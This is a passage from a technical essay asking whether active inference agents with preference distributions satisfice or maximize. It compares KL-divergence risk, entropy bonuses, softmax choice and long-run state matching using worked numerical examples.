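# Do agents with preference distributions satisfice rather than maximize?

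## What is a preference distribution, and what would count as satisficing?

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that treats perception and action as two parts of one process of statistical inference. Karl Friston and colleagues at University College London developed it to explain how brains work, and other researchers now also use it to build artificial agents. In this theory, an agent has a model of how hidden states of the world cause its observations. It uses this model to estimate which state it is in and to predict the outcomes of each plan it might carry out. A plan is a sequence of actions, which the active inference literature calls a "policy". The agent then favours plans whose predicted outcomes are close to the ones it wants.

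Active inference represents an agent's preferences as a probability distribution over outcomes, called a preference distribution. Each possible outcome receives a share of probability, the shares add up to one, and more desirable outcomes receive larger shares. Economists, by contrast, typically give each outcome a number, its utility, and take the rational choice to be the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility weighted by the probability of each outcome. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) describes a preference as something the agent believes it is likely to work towards. A belief in this sense is any probability distribution over a variable, whether or not the agent is conscious of it.

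The reason for expressing preferences as probabilities comes from biology. Living creatures can survive only within a narrow range of temperatures, as *Introducing a Bayesian model of selective attention based on active inference* (2019) notes, and the same is true of oxygen and blood glucose levels. A distribution concentrated on the survivable values therefore describes both what a creature needs and what an observer would expect to measure if the creature is still alive. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of a human body temperature near 37°C, which they treat as an inborn preference that experience cannot change.

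The mathematics doesn't restrict preferences to bodily needs, however. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, gave simulated agents preference distributions over locations in a small grid world, some "hard" and some "soft" depending on how strongly the agent was meant to prefer its goal. They also point out that researchers testing active inference on reinforcement learning tasks, where an agent normally learns to maximize a reward signal, often make the reward the preferred observation.

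### How the agent scores a plan

Suppose a room can be warm or cold, and an agent's preference distribution, C, gives warm a probability of 0.9 and cold 0.1. We can calculate four quantities from probabilities like these.

The surprisal of an outcome is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. Under C, a warm room has a surprisal of 0.105 and a cold room 2.303, in units called nats. Papers on active inference often shorten "surprisal" to "surprise". An agent that minimizes surprise avoids outcomes that its own model considers improbable.

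Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average surprisal of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. C has an entropy of 0.325 nats. A fair coin has 0.693 nats, the maximum for two outcomes, and a certain outcome has zero.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one distribution is from another. Write Q for the predicted distribution, which is the distribution over outcomes that the agent expects if it follows a given plan. The divergence of Q from C is then

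KL[Q ‖ C] = Σ Q(o) ln( Q(o) / C(o) ),

where the sum runs over the outcomes o. If the agent leaves the heater off and expects warm and cold with equal probability, the divergence is 0.511 nats. If it turns the heater on and expects warmth with probability 0.8, the divergence is 0.044. The measure is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and it is not symmetric: with Q and C swapped, the figure for the plan without heating would be 0.368. Active inference puts the predicted distribution first, and that ordering matters a good deal for what the agent ends up doing.

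Expected free energy, G, is the score that the agent tries to make small. In its basic form it has two terms:

G(plan) = KL[Q(o | plan) ‖ C(o)] + E[ H(P(o | s)) ].

The left-hand term is the risk, the KL divergence just described. Economists usually use "risk" to mean the variance of payoffs, which is a different quantity. The right-hand term is the ambiguity, which is the entropy H of the observations that a hidden state s would produce, averaged over the states the agent expects to reach. A thermometer that reads correctly nine times in ten, whatever the state of the room, contributes 0.325 nats of ambiguity, and a broken one that reads at random contributes 0.693. If two plans have equal risk, the agent prefers the one that leaves it with the working thermometer. Da Costa and colleagues compare this to switching on a light in the dark.

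The formula varies between papers. Some define preferences over hidden states and others over observations, and Torresan and colleagues also subtract terms that reward plans that teach the agent about its environment. When the agent can see the state of the world directly, the choice between states and observations makes no difference and the ambiguity is zero, so the basic score equals the risk. That case is the easiest one in which to examine whether the agent maximizes.

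The usual way to turn scores into choices is the softmax rule, which gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−γG). The number γ, called the policy precision, sets how reliably the agent chooses the plan with the lowest score. With no ambiguity and γ at 1, the agent in the example turns the heater on with a probability of about 61 percent. With γ at 10, the probability is about 99 percent. In *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013), the agent draws its actions at random from its beliefs about plans. It also infers γ from its situation, as a measure of confidence that it can reach its goals. Torresan and colleagues' agents instead add up the probabilities of all the plans that call for a given action and take the action with the largest sum. Randomness in an agent's choices may therefore come from the choice rule alone, so it is poor evidence about the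 agent's preferences.

### Four ways of not maximizing

Readers often conclude that an agent under this scheme "does not maximize", which can mean at least four things. Evidence for one need not support the others.

The best known is satisficing. Herbert Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, doubted that people can do the calculations that economic theory assumed they could do. He proposed a simpler procedure in which people set a threshold, the aspiration level, and take the first option that meets it. (The word "satisfice" followed in 1956.) In one of Simon's examples, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory. Simon noted that offers may arrive one at a time, so a seller who would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 never has to choose between them. Chess players similarly look for a good move instead of the best one. In two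 middle-game positions Simon tried, the procedure cut roughly 10²⁴ legal lines of play to fewer than 100 worth examining.

Stopping at a threshold does not prove that an agent satisfices, though. In Simon's own appendix, a seller who knows the probabilities of future offers can calculate the acceptance price that maximizes the expected sale price. This acceptance price equals what the seller can expect to receive by turning down today's offers and setting later thresholds optimally. Such a seller is maximizing but looks just like a satisficer, since both refuse low offers and accept the first one that is high enough. An agent gives stronger evidence of satisficing if it stops when it would lose nothing by looking further and would probably find something better.

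Homeostasis differs from satisficing. A homeostatic system returns a variable to a set point or keeps it within a range, as a body does with its temperature. It corrects deviations in both directions, since 39°C is as much a problem as 35°C. This rules out seeking ever more of the variable, but it doesn't limit how hard the system works to control it. A controller that burns any amount of fuel to get from 36.9°C to exactly 37°C is homeostatic, but it also maximizes a utility function that peaks at 37°C. A satisficer that accepts anything between 36°C and 38°C would not adjust the heating at 36.9°C.

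A boundedly rational agent has limited time, information or computing power, and may settle for a worse option because finding the best one would take too much effort. Such an agent should choose better as thinking becomes easier, but a satisficer with a fixed threshold need not. Da Costa and colleagues describe a shortcut in which an agent stops evaluating a plan once its expected free energy rises far above that of the best plan. Simon's procedure saves effort differently, by stopping the search once it finds a good plan. It is open to dispute whether bounded rationality departs from maximizing at all. The entry *Bounded Rationality* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view, common in economics, that these agents are utility maximizers once one writes down all their constraints.

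In this literature, the "bounded" in "bounded rationality" has a second meaning. Friston and colleagues describe bounded rationality as approximate Bayesian inference, where the bound is free energy, a mathematical upper bound on surprisal that an agent can compute when it cannot compute surprisal itself. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, distinguish two kinds of free energy with similar formulas. One trades off expected cost against uncertainty and provides a rule for agents with limited capacity to process information. The other, which active inference uses, measures how far an agent's beliefs and plans deviate from a reference model. So a free energy in an agent's objective is not, by itself, evidence that the agent limits how much it thinks.

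Mild optimization, a term from AI safety research, means limiting how hard an agent pursues its objective so that it is unlikely to choose extreme strategies. One proposed design, the quantilizer, samples at random from the best fraction of actions instead of taking the top one. To test for mildness, one could add an extreme plan to the agent's options that scores slightly better than every ordinary plan. A maximizer would switch to the new plan, while a mild optimizer would rarely pick it. Satisficing doesn't protect against extreme plans, because all plans that meet the threshold are equally acceptable.

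### What the literature claims

*The anatomy of choice* supports more than one of these readings. Friston and colleagues start from an agent with one built-in expectation, that it will follow plans which minimize the KL divergence between the final states it can reach and the final states it desires. From this they derive softmax choice, a bonus for exploration, bounded rationality in the sense above, and expected utility theory as a special case. They get the last result by splitting the divergence into an expected utility and an entropy. Their worked example is close to Simon's house sale. The agent holds a low offer and must decide whether to accept it or risk losing it by waiting for a higher one.

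According to the same paper, "there is no value function" in active inference. Minimizing free energy leads an agent to occupy some states more often than others, and an observer can label those states valuable, so value is a consequence of behaviour rather than its cause. This does not imply that the agent would pass up a better outcome for an adequate one.

Other papers draw the contrast with maximizing more sharply. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* (2014) says that in active inference, action brings about the outcomes that are most plausible given the agent's beliefs, whereas in decision theory the agent maximizes the value of outcomes. But it adds that if those beliefs reflect utility, the agent will in effect seek the outcomes with the greatest utility. Its model builds the preference distribution by applying a softmax to objective returns, with a parameter β, the preference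 sharpness, that controls how strongly probability concentrates on the best outcomes. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) also presents a preference distribution as an alternative to reward maximization, then describes that distribution as proportional to an exponentiated reward. In both papers, the preference distribution replaces the reward function but still contains all of its information about which outcomes are better and by how much.

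The disagreement extends to the risk term itself. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) describes risk as how far the agent expects to deviate from its preferred states, which suggests an agent that wants to match a pattern and has no reason to go beyond it. *Normative active inference* (2025) says that minimizing risk brings agents closer to outcomes that rank higher in their preferences, which sounds like maximizing. *EcoNet* (2025), which applies active inference to household energy use, rearranges expected free energy and describes the agent as maximizing both expected utility and information gain.

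All three describe a divergence between a predicted distribution and a preferred one. If an agent's preferred distribution gives a warm room 90 percent probability and the agent could make the room warm for certain, would it do so, or would it hold back to keep the probability of a cold room at 10 percent?

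## How does matching a distribution differ from maximizing expected utility?

An agent that only minimized risk would not always make its most preferred outcome as likely as possible. If it made the room warm for certain, the KL divergence from its preference distribution (90 percent warm, 10 percent cold) would be −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats. The heater in the earlier example warms the room only 80 percent of the time, but its divergence is 0.044 nats, so the agent prefers it to a heater that never fails. A heater that works 90 percent of the time has a divergence of zero, the lowest possible value. An expected utility maximizer that prefers warm rooms to cold ones would choose the heater that never fails.

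The reason becomes clear when we split the risk into two parts. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of two logarithms, so

risk = KL[Q ‖ C] = Σ Q(o) ln Q(o) − Σ Q(o) ln C(o) = −H[Q] − E_Q[ln C].

The term E_Q[ln C] is an ordinary expected utility, with ln C(o) as the utility of each outcome, and H[Q] is the entropy of the predicted distribution. An agent that minimizes risk therefore maximizes expected utility plus entropy, which is higher when the outcome is more uncertain.

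Suppose a deer can feed in an orchard, in a meadow or beside a road, and its preference distribution gives these sites probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table compares some plans the deer might follow.

| Where the plan leads | Expected utility, E_Q[ln C] | Entropy, H[Q] | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard for certain | −0.511 | 0 | 0.511 |
| Meadow for certain | −1.204 | 0 | 1.204 |
| Orchard or meadow, 50/50 | −0.857 | 0.693 | 0.164 |
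| Orchard or roadside, 50/50 | −1.407 | 0.693 | 0.714 |
| All three sites, in proportion to C | −0.898 | 0.898 | 0 |

Going to the orchard for certain has the highest expected utility, but it has a higher risk than a coin flip between the orchard and the meadow, which in turn has a higher risk than a lottery with the same probabilities as C. Even choosing among the three sites with equal probability has a risk of only 0.24. The deer would also rather toss a coin between its best and worst sites than go to the middle one for certain, although the coin toss has the lower expected utility.

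The bonus is largest, relative to the expected utility lost, for small probabilities. If the deer adds a 1 percent chance of ending up at the roadside to an otherwise certain trip to the orchard, its risk falls from 0.511 to 0.473. A small enough chance of any other outcome with a positive probability under C would also lower its risk. An outcome with zero probability under C has a utility of minus infinity, so even a tiny chance of it makes the risk infinite.

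The formula measures the entropy of a single plan's outcomes. The deer can get the bonus only if one of its plans leaves its destination uncertain, such as a plan to follow a herd that wanders between the sites.

Unlike in economics, the scale of the utilities also matters here. An expected utility maximizer makes the same choices if all its utilities are doubled, but doubling the deer's utilities would halve the relative weight of the entropy bonus. If C is proportional to exp(βR) for some reward R, then minimizing risk is the same as maximizing E[R] + H[Q]/β, as Wei (2024) shows in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*. The bonus therefore shrinks as β grows, and *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) works out the limit in which it vanishes.

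### Preferring a lottery to its prizes

The deer violates the independence axiom, one of the axioms about rational preferences on which expected utility theory rests. The axiom requires that an agent that prefers A to B also prefer a lottery with A as one of its prizes to the same lottery with B in A's place. The deer prefers the orchard to the meadow. Suppose it must feed in the orchard if a coin lands heads, but can choose where to feed if the coin lands tails. If it chooses the orchard for tails, it is certain to feed there, and its risk is 0.511. If it chooses the meadow, its risk is 0.164. It therefore prefers the meadow for tails, although it prefers the orchard when the two are offered on their own.

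The simplest case has two outcomes that the agent likes equally, so C gives each one half. Either outcome for certain has a risk of ln 2, or about 0.693, while a fair coin flip between them has a risk of zero, so the agent strictly prefers the flip. An expected utility maximizer would have to be indifferent among all three options, since the flip can only produce one of two equally good outcomes.

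Once the coin has landed, the agent knows which outcome it will get, and its risk is back to 0.693. If it scores its plans again before acting on the result, it will prefer a new toss to accepting the first. An agent that kept reconsidering could toss coins indefinitely, and would even pay a small amount for each toss.

The violation arises because the value of an outcome depends on what else might happen. In expected utility theory, a 10 percent chance of the meadow adds the same amount to a plan's value whatever the other 90 percent contains, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities. A linear function always has a maximum at a corner of the space of lotteries, where one outcome is certain, so a maximizer that can choose any lottery never needs to randomize. Risk is a curved function of the probabilities, and its minimum lies in the interior, at C.

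The agent is still an optimizer. It ranks every plan by a single number and takes the best one, although that number depends on the whole distribution of outcomes instead of being an average over them. It has no threshold above which plans are good enough. If one plan has a risk of 0.02 and another has a risk of 0.01, it picks the second, and it would keep looking for a better one if searching took no time or effort. Risk cannot fall below zero, and only one predicted distribution reaches zero, whereas a satisficer would accept a wide range of distributions. A plan that sends the deer to the orchard 61 percent of the time still has a risk above zero.

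### Evidence and divergence objectives

*Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) uses this difference to sort theories of action into two families. Both start from a preference distribution C, which the paper calls the desire distribution. An agent with an evidence objective maximizes E_Q[ln C], the expected log probability of its future observations under C, which is the expected utility from the table. An agent with a divergence objective minimizes KL[Q ‖ C], which is the risk.

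A numerical example illustrates the difference between the evidence and divergence objectives. The preference distribution was the sum of two bell curves, one centred on 1 with a variance of 1 and one centred on 4 with a variance of 0.4. The predicted distribution also consisted of two bell curves, whose means and variances an optimizer could adjust freely. The predicted distribution collapsed into an extremely narrow spike at the mode, the most preferred value, under the evidence objective, but came to match the preference distribution almost exactly under the divergence objective.

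This simulation had no agent and no environmental limits, so the result shows what each objective rewards when every distribution is achievable. In most environments, an agent has a limited set of plans, and perhaps none of them would produce a distribution close to two bell curves.

Millidge and colleagues describe the divergence objective as keeping the future as broad as possible while the agent attains its goals, which follows directly from the entropy bonus. They also describe the evidence objective as keeping the future as narrow as possible, because it equals minus the divergence minus the entropy. This second description is misleading, because an expected utility maximizer doesn't care about entropy. If two outcomes are equally good, it is indifferent between a coin flip over them and getting one for certain. Its predictions become narrow when one outcome is better than the rest,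 because putting probability on any other outcome lowers expected utility.

They suggest that the divergence objective could explain why people sometimes spread their choices over several options when always taking the best one would bring a higher reward. This proposal needs to be tested against experiments with people.

### Noise that teaches nothing

So far the agent has minimized only risk. Expected free energy is the sum of risk and ambiguity, and adding ambiguity changes which kinds of uncertainty the agent gets a bonus for.

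An agent can be uncertain about its future observations for two reasons. It may not know which state it will be in, and its observations may be noisy even when the state is fixed. Information theory splits the entropy of the observations accordingly:

H[Q(o)] = expected information gain + ambiguity.

The expected information gain is how far, on average, an observation will move the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. It is measured as the KL divergence of the updated beliefs from the earlier ones. Substituting this into the formula for expected free energy gives

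G = −E_Q[ln C(o)] − H[Q(o)] + ambiguity
= −E_Q[ln C(o)] − expected information gain.

Risk includes a bonus for both kinds of uncertainty, and the ambiguity term cancels exactly the part that comes from noise. Papers use both forms of G, and *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) includes a proof that they are equal.

Suppose an agent likes red and green lights equally. If it looks at a lamp that is always red, G is 0.693. If the lamp flickers between red and green at random, an ambiguity of 0.693 cancels the entropy bonus of 0.693, and G is again 0.693. But if the agent can tell from the lamp's colour which of two equally likely rooms it is in, there is no ambiguity to cancel the bonus, and G is zero. The flickering lamp and the informative one produce the same predicted distribution over colours, so their risk is identical, and an agent that minimized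 risk alone would be indifferent between them.

The deer still gets its full bonus because it observes where it is feeding without noise, so arriving at a site counts as learning which site it has reached. "Information" in this formula includes learning how a coin landed, even if the agent tossed the coin itself and has no further use for the result. The preference for lotteries and the resulting violation of the independence axiom therefore remain in G whenever the randomness affects the state of the world and the agent can observe the result.

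*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes agents that minimize expected free energy as choosing actions that make outcomes predictable, whereas an entropy bonus encourages a broad range of outcomes. These descriptions are compatible because each applies to a different term of the expected free energy. The agent seeks states in which its observations are reliable, but it can still favour uncertainty about which of those states it will reach.

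In the doctoral thesis *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, Millidge (2021) reaches the same result from the other direction, starting with an agent that tries to match the joint distribution of states and observations to a desired one. This agent's objective is expected free energy with an added bonus for noisy observations. Unlike an active inference agent, a pure matching agent would therefore value the flickering lamp.

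For this reason, Millidge and colleagues conclude that expected free energy is not strictly a divergence objective. In their analysis, it differs from the (negative) evidence objective by the expected information gain and an error that arises when the agent's inferences are only approximate. They argue that both terms should shrink towards zero as the agent learns about its surroundings, leaving the evidence objective and making the agent an ordinary expected utility maximizer.

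That argument depends on the environment being ultimately deterministic, as they acknowledge. A deer following an unpredictable herd learns something new each day from where the herd goes, so its information gain stays positive however well it knows the three sites and the herd's habits. The convergence does apply to uncertainty that the agent can resolve permanently, such as which of two boxes contains food when the food never moves.

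### Information as a means to reward

A bonus for information can be compatible with maximizing. A reward maximizer that cannot see everything also explores, because it can use what it learns to get more reward later. Wei asks how closely the bonus in expected free energy approximates this behaviour.

The standard form of G scores fixed sequences of actions. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) points out that this form does not represent how later actions would change in response to what the agent observes. A planner that uses it undervalues information, since it evaluates each sequence as if it would learn nothing before the end. Wei compares three planners: an optimal one that anticipates its future observations, one that ignores them, and the active inference agent, which ignores them but adds the expected information gain to its reward. The upper bound on the active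 inference agent's shortfall from the optimal planner is lower than the bound for the planner without the information bonus.

The result needs strong assumptions. The reward must matter enough that curiosity doesn't distract the agent, and each step must offer at least 2 nats of information, which is more than the answer to a yes-or-no question can provide. A lower upper bound also doesn't guarantee a smaller shortfall in any particular task. Still, the result gives a reason to treat some of the bonus as a rough substitute for better planning.

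This interpretation no longer works with a better planner. In a newer version called sophisticated inference, the agent does anticipate how future observations will change its beliefs, so it already values information for the reward it will bring. The information bonus is added to that value, so the agent also values information for its own sake and departs from maximizing reward. Wei notes that such an agent may gather more information than its task requires, unless its preferences are strong enough to outweigh the bonus.

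### Wanting states or wanting observations

Everything in the last two subsections assumed that the agent has preferences over its observations. Many papers define them over hidden states instead, and replace the risk over observations with a risk over states. The score is then

G = −E_Q[ln C(s)] − H[Q(s)] + ambiguity.

In this version, the entropy bonus applies to states, and ambiguity no longer cancels any of it. Ambiguity is just a penalty for reaching states where observations are unreliable.

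Defining preferences over states instead of observations can change what an agent does. Suppose an agent likes a warm room and a cold room equally, and its broken thermometer shows "warm" or "cold" at random. It can make the room warm for certain or let a coin flip decide. With preferences over observations, both plans score 0.693, because the readings are random either way. With preferences over states, the certain plan scores 1.386 and the coin flip 0.693. Lower scores are better, so the agent prefers the coin flip, even though it will never find out whether the room is warm or cold.

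In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues try to derive four of the competing formulas in the literature from a single definition. If they start from risk over observations plus ambiguity, they recover the form with expected utility and information gain exactly. The version with risk over states is then an upper bound on that starting definition. In the thermometer example, the gap between the two is 0.693 for the certain plan and zero for the coin flip. Da Costa and colleagues, in their 2020 synthesis, move from one version to the other by assuming that this gap is close to zero. That assumption is safe when observations reveal the state, but the example shows that it can fail badly when they don't.

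Champion and colleagues also find that an agent cannot combine just any preferences over observations with preferences over states. In their example, a sensor reports the true state with probability 0.6, and the agent wants one of the two readings 80 percent of the time. Even if the corresponding state were certain, that reading would appear only 60 percent of the time. Solving for the preferred states gives probabilities of 2 and −1, which are impossible. Only preferences between 40 and 60 percent for each reading are consistent with this sensor.

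Neither definition is clearly the right one. According to Champion and colleagues, the literature contains a justification for the version with states, which assumes that the agent reaches its preferred distribution over states. But they can recover only two of the four formulas from that version. They can recover all four from the version with observations, though so far the only argument for it is that it is intuitive. They leave open whether the two versions lead to different behaviour in practice. Anyone who claims that "active inference agents" seek or avoid uncertainty therefore needs to specify the version, unless the agent can observe the state directly, in which case the two are the same.

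### Is the agent averse to large losses?

In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that minimizing expected free energy makes agents avoid choices that could lead to a large loss, even when the expected payoff is neutral. One might expect an agent with an entropy bonus to be reckless instead, because a spread of outcomes usually includes some bad ones. They derive expected free energy from assumptions about the physics of large biological systems, chiefly that an agent responds deterministically to its environment.

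Their demonstration uses a simulated T-shaped maze. The agent starts in the middle and makes two moves. One of the top arms pays $1,000 for each step the agent spends there and the other costs $1,000 per step, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The bottom arm contains a coloured cue that tells it. The agent can look at the cue first and then collect $1,000. It can also go straight to one of the top arms and find out that way, but it may lose $1,000 on that move.

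They compare three agents:

- The active inference agent goes to the cue and then to the reward, and ends with $1,000 every time.
- An agent that maximizes expected reward sees an expected payoff of zero for every first move and picks one at random. A quarter of the time it stays in the middle and learns nothing.
- An agent that maximizes expected reward plus information gain always leaves the middle, but has no preference between the cue and the top arms. It ends with $2,000, $1,000 or nothing, each a third of the time.

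The last agent earns $1,000 on average, the same as the active inference agent, so the two differ in how much their winnings vary. We can conclude little about reward maximization in general from the pure reward maximizer's weak performance, because this agent looks only one move ahead. A maximizer that planned both moves would never stay in the middle, because leaving allows it to find the reward.

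Given the preferences in the simulation, the aversion to loss doesn't follow from the formula for risk. Up to a constant, these preferences assign a log probability of 1,000 to the reward, −1,000 to the punishment and zero to everything else. A gamble between the two arms therefore has the same expected utility as a visit to the cue. The entropy is also the same, because the only uncertainty in both cases is which arm holds the reward. The agent's location and the reward's position fully determine its observations, so neither plan has any ambiguity. As a result, the two plans score the same, both on the first move and over the two moves together.

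Entropy could hardly matter in this maze anyway. A dollar counts as one nat of utility, so the bonus for a fair coin flip is worth about 69 cents. With stakes of $1,000, the agent is in effect an expected utility maximizer. Where the bonus is large enough to matter, it makes an agent more willing to gamble, as in the deer's choice between a guaranteed meadow and a coin flip over the orchard and the roadside.

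An active inference agent can be averse to losses, but the aversion has to come from its preference distribution. The agent will turn down an even gamble if, relative to the neutral outcome, a loss lowers the log probability more than an equal gain raises it. Economists explain risk aversion in much the same way, with a utility function that falls more steeply for losses than it rises for gains.

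Da Costa and colleagues concede that an ordinary reward can reproduce the behaviour. If staying in the middle costs $1 and the loss counts as −$1,001 instead of −$1,000, both of the other agents act exactly like the active inference agent. The first change stops the pure reward maximizer from staying put, and the second makes the cue better than a gamble on the top arms. Changes of one dollar are enough because the options were already tied. Da Costa and colleagues object that nobody can say whether the right figure is −$1,001 or −$1,005, that the choice would affect behaviour in more complicated environments, and that tuning rewards by hand is difficult. They would rather use the true monetary payoff and have the objective produce the cautious behaviour. But someone still has to make the same decision in another form by choosing how quickly the preference distribution falls off as losses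 grow.

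## Does the agent spread its behaviour or go to the most preferred outcome?

Whether the agent spreads its behaviour or goes to the most preferred outcome depends on which distribution it compares with C. It can compare the outcomes of one plan, the outcomes of a lottery over several plans, or the share of time it spends in each state over a long run. A deer with preferences of 0.6 for the orchard, 0.3 for the meadow and 0.1 for the roadside would feed differently in each case. Active inference agents normally score one plan at a time.

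### One plan at a time

Suppose the deer no longer has a wandering herd to follow. It has three plans, each leading to one site for certain. With no entropy bonus, the risk of each plan is −ln C for its site: 0.511 for the orchard, 1.204 for the meadow and 2.303 for the roadside. If the deer takes the plan with the lowest risk, it feeds in the orchard every day.

Softer preferences wouldn't change this. If C were 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the orchard would have a risk of 1.079 and the other sites 1.109 each, so the deer would still always go to the orchard. When every outcome is certain, risk ranks the plans the same way expected utility does, and only the order of the probabilities in C affects which plan is best.

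The same holds for longer plans. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* extends preferences from single states to sequences by multiplying the states' probabilities, so if a plan's outcome is certain, its risk is the sum of the risks for each day. Ten days in the orchard have a total risk of 5.11. A rota with six days in the orchard, three in the meadow and one at the roadside would divide the deer's time exactly as C does, but its risk is 8.98. The paper describes agents as minimizing expected free energy to "maintain themselves distributed according to a target distribution", yet a deer with this score would reject the rota. To make it choose the rota, a designer would have to write preferences over whole sequences, with more probability on the balanced ones.

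Millidge and colleagues write that minimizing a divergence leads to probability matching, or choosing each option in proportion to a probability instead of always choosing the best one. But their formula scores one sequence of actions at a time. If each sequence has a guaranteed outcome, the best-scoring sequence is the one that leads to the peak of C, so any probability matching must have another source.

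### Randomness from the choice rule

The spread in behaviour may come from the softmax rule. When G is −ln C, the deer samples its plans in proportion to C^γ. The table gives the percentage of days on which the deer would visit each site.

| Policy precision, γ | Orchard | Meadow | Roadside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.3 | 33.4 | 19.3 |
| 1 | 60.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 78.3 | 19.6 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 94.0 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
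| 10 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

At γ = 1 the deer's choices reproduce C exactly. The spread comes from γ, not from the risk term, although the deer looks as if it is trying to match its preferences. An expected utility maximizer with utilities ln C and no entropy bonus would have the same scores, so under the same choice rule it would feed at each site as often as the deer does.

The match can also fail if the deer counts different paths to the same site as separate plans. Suppose three paths lead to the roadside. At γ = 1, each path gets a weight of 0.1, so the roadside's total weight is 0.3. The deer now feeds there on 25 percent of days and in the orchard on only 50 percent, even though its preferences over sites haven't changed.

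Some active inference agents take the most probable action instead of sampling. If the deer did this, it would go to the orchard every day, even with γ at 1.

An observer would also find it hard to infer the deer's preferences from its choices. If C is proportional to exp(βR), the choice probabilities are proportional to exp(γβR), so only the product of γ and β affects them. A deer with weak preferences and a reliable choice rule can behave just like one with strong preferences and a noisy rule, as long as every outcome is certain.

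### Committing to a lottery

An agent can also spread its behaviour on purpose, if it can choose a lottery over plans and scores the lottery as a whole. *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022) describes such a lottery, called a mixture policy. The agent draws one of several strategies with fixed probabilities and follows it to the end. The expected frequency of each state is the average of its frequencies under the separate strategies, weighted by those probabilities.

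If the deer draws lots with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the lottery matches C and has a risk of zero. But if the deer scored the three plans separately and averaged the results, the same lottery would score 0.898, which is worse than the 0.511 for going straight to the orchard. The two calculations are related by

risk of the lottery = average risk of its plans − I,

where I is the mutual information between plan and outcome, or how much one learns about the outcome from knowing which plan the agent drew. Here the plan settles the outcome completely, so I is the full entropy of the lottery, 0.898 nats. Since I is never negative, a lottery's risk is never higher than the average risk of its plans, and it is lower whenever the plans in it lead to different distributions of outcomes.

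The extra paths to the roadside distinguish this agent from one that merely samples at γ = 1. A deer that scores whole lotteries would split the roadside's 10 percent among the three paths and still feed in the orchard on 60 percent of days.

Scoring the plans again after the draw undoes the match, as it does with the coin toss between two equally good outcomes. A deer whose lot fell on the roadside would go to the orchard instead. Matching through a lottery therefore requires an unusual set of options, and the agent must also commit to the result of the draw even though the risk of the individual plans gives it a reason not to.

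### Matching over a long run

C could instead describe how an agent should divide its time. The deer could then match C in several ways. It could pick a site at random at the start of each season, with the probabilities given by C, and stay there. Its record would then match C over many seasons, though it used only one site in each. It could pick a site this way every morning instead, which would bring it close to C over a long season, but over ten days would produce exactly six, three and one visits only about 11 percent of the time. Or it could keep count and follow a rota, which needs no randomness.

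Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied objectives like this under the name of state marginal matching. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, minimized the KL divergence between the states an agent visits and a target distribution. They show that this amounts to giving the agent a reward of

ln(target probability of a state) − ln(how often the agent visits it).

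If the deer has spent 80 percent of its time in the orchard, 15 percent in the meadow and 5 percent at the roadside, the reward is −0.29 for the orchard and 0.69 for each of the other two sites. The deer has a reason to leave the orchard because it has been there so much. Neither the risk of a single plan nor the softmax rule gives it that reason.

A reward that depends on the agent's own behaviour makes training unstable. In a small grid world, an agent that always responded to its latest behaviour swung back and forth between the left and right halves. Lee and colleagues solved this by making the agent respond to the average of its whole training history. Once trained, the agent picks one of its past strategies at random at the start of each episode. It therefore matches the target over many episodes, but may cover only part of it in a single episode.

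In one experiment, a three-fingered robot hand learned to turn a knob, with a uniform target distribution over all angles. It turned the knob further in both directions than a hand trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that rewards random actions rather than varied states. The uniform target was meant to encourage exploration as a means to later reward. A robot that has practised reaching every angle can quickly learn a task that requires a particular one.

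Long-run matching differs more fundamentally from ordinary reward maximization than a noisy choice rule does. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some goals of this type, no fixed reward for states and actions has the same set of optimal solutions. Any fixed reward has at least one optimal strategy that always takes the same action in the same state, but for some goals, such as visiting states as evenly as possible, no such strategy is optimal. A reward-maximizing algorithm can still solve these problems if one changes the reward during training and averages the resulting strategies, which is close to what Lee and colleagues did.

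The proof concerns averages over a long run. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that have only one run. In one of their simulations, the agent had 12 steps and a target of spending one third of its time in one state and two thirds in the other. The strategy that was optimal for a single run hit the target every time, while the one that was optimal on average over infinitely many runs sometimes missed it.

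A single-run strategy can do this because it accounts for where the agent has already been. Mutti and colleagues show that if each "state" contains the agent's full history, one can express the goal as an ordinary reward given at the end of the run. The agent is then a maximizer again and doesn't need to randomize, although the number of histories it must consider grows exponentially with the length of the run. A deer following its rota could be maximizing a utility function over seasons, even though no fixed utility for individual sites would explain why it keeps moving.

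### An agent with flat preferences

In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Manolis Mylonas and Rubén Moreno-Bote simulated an active inference agent whose C favours no place over any other. The agent moves on a grid of 5 by 5 cells, with food sources in two opposite corners. It uses one unit of energy at each step and can store 30. A source that contains food restores 15 units, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. The sources fill and empty at random, and the agent has to stand on one to find out whether it contains food.

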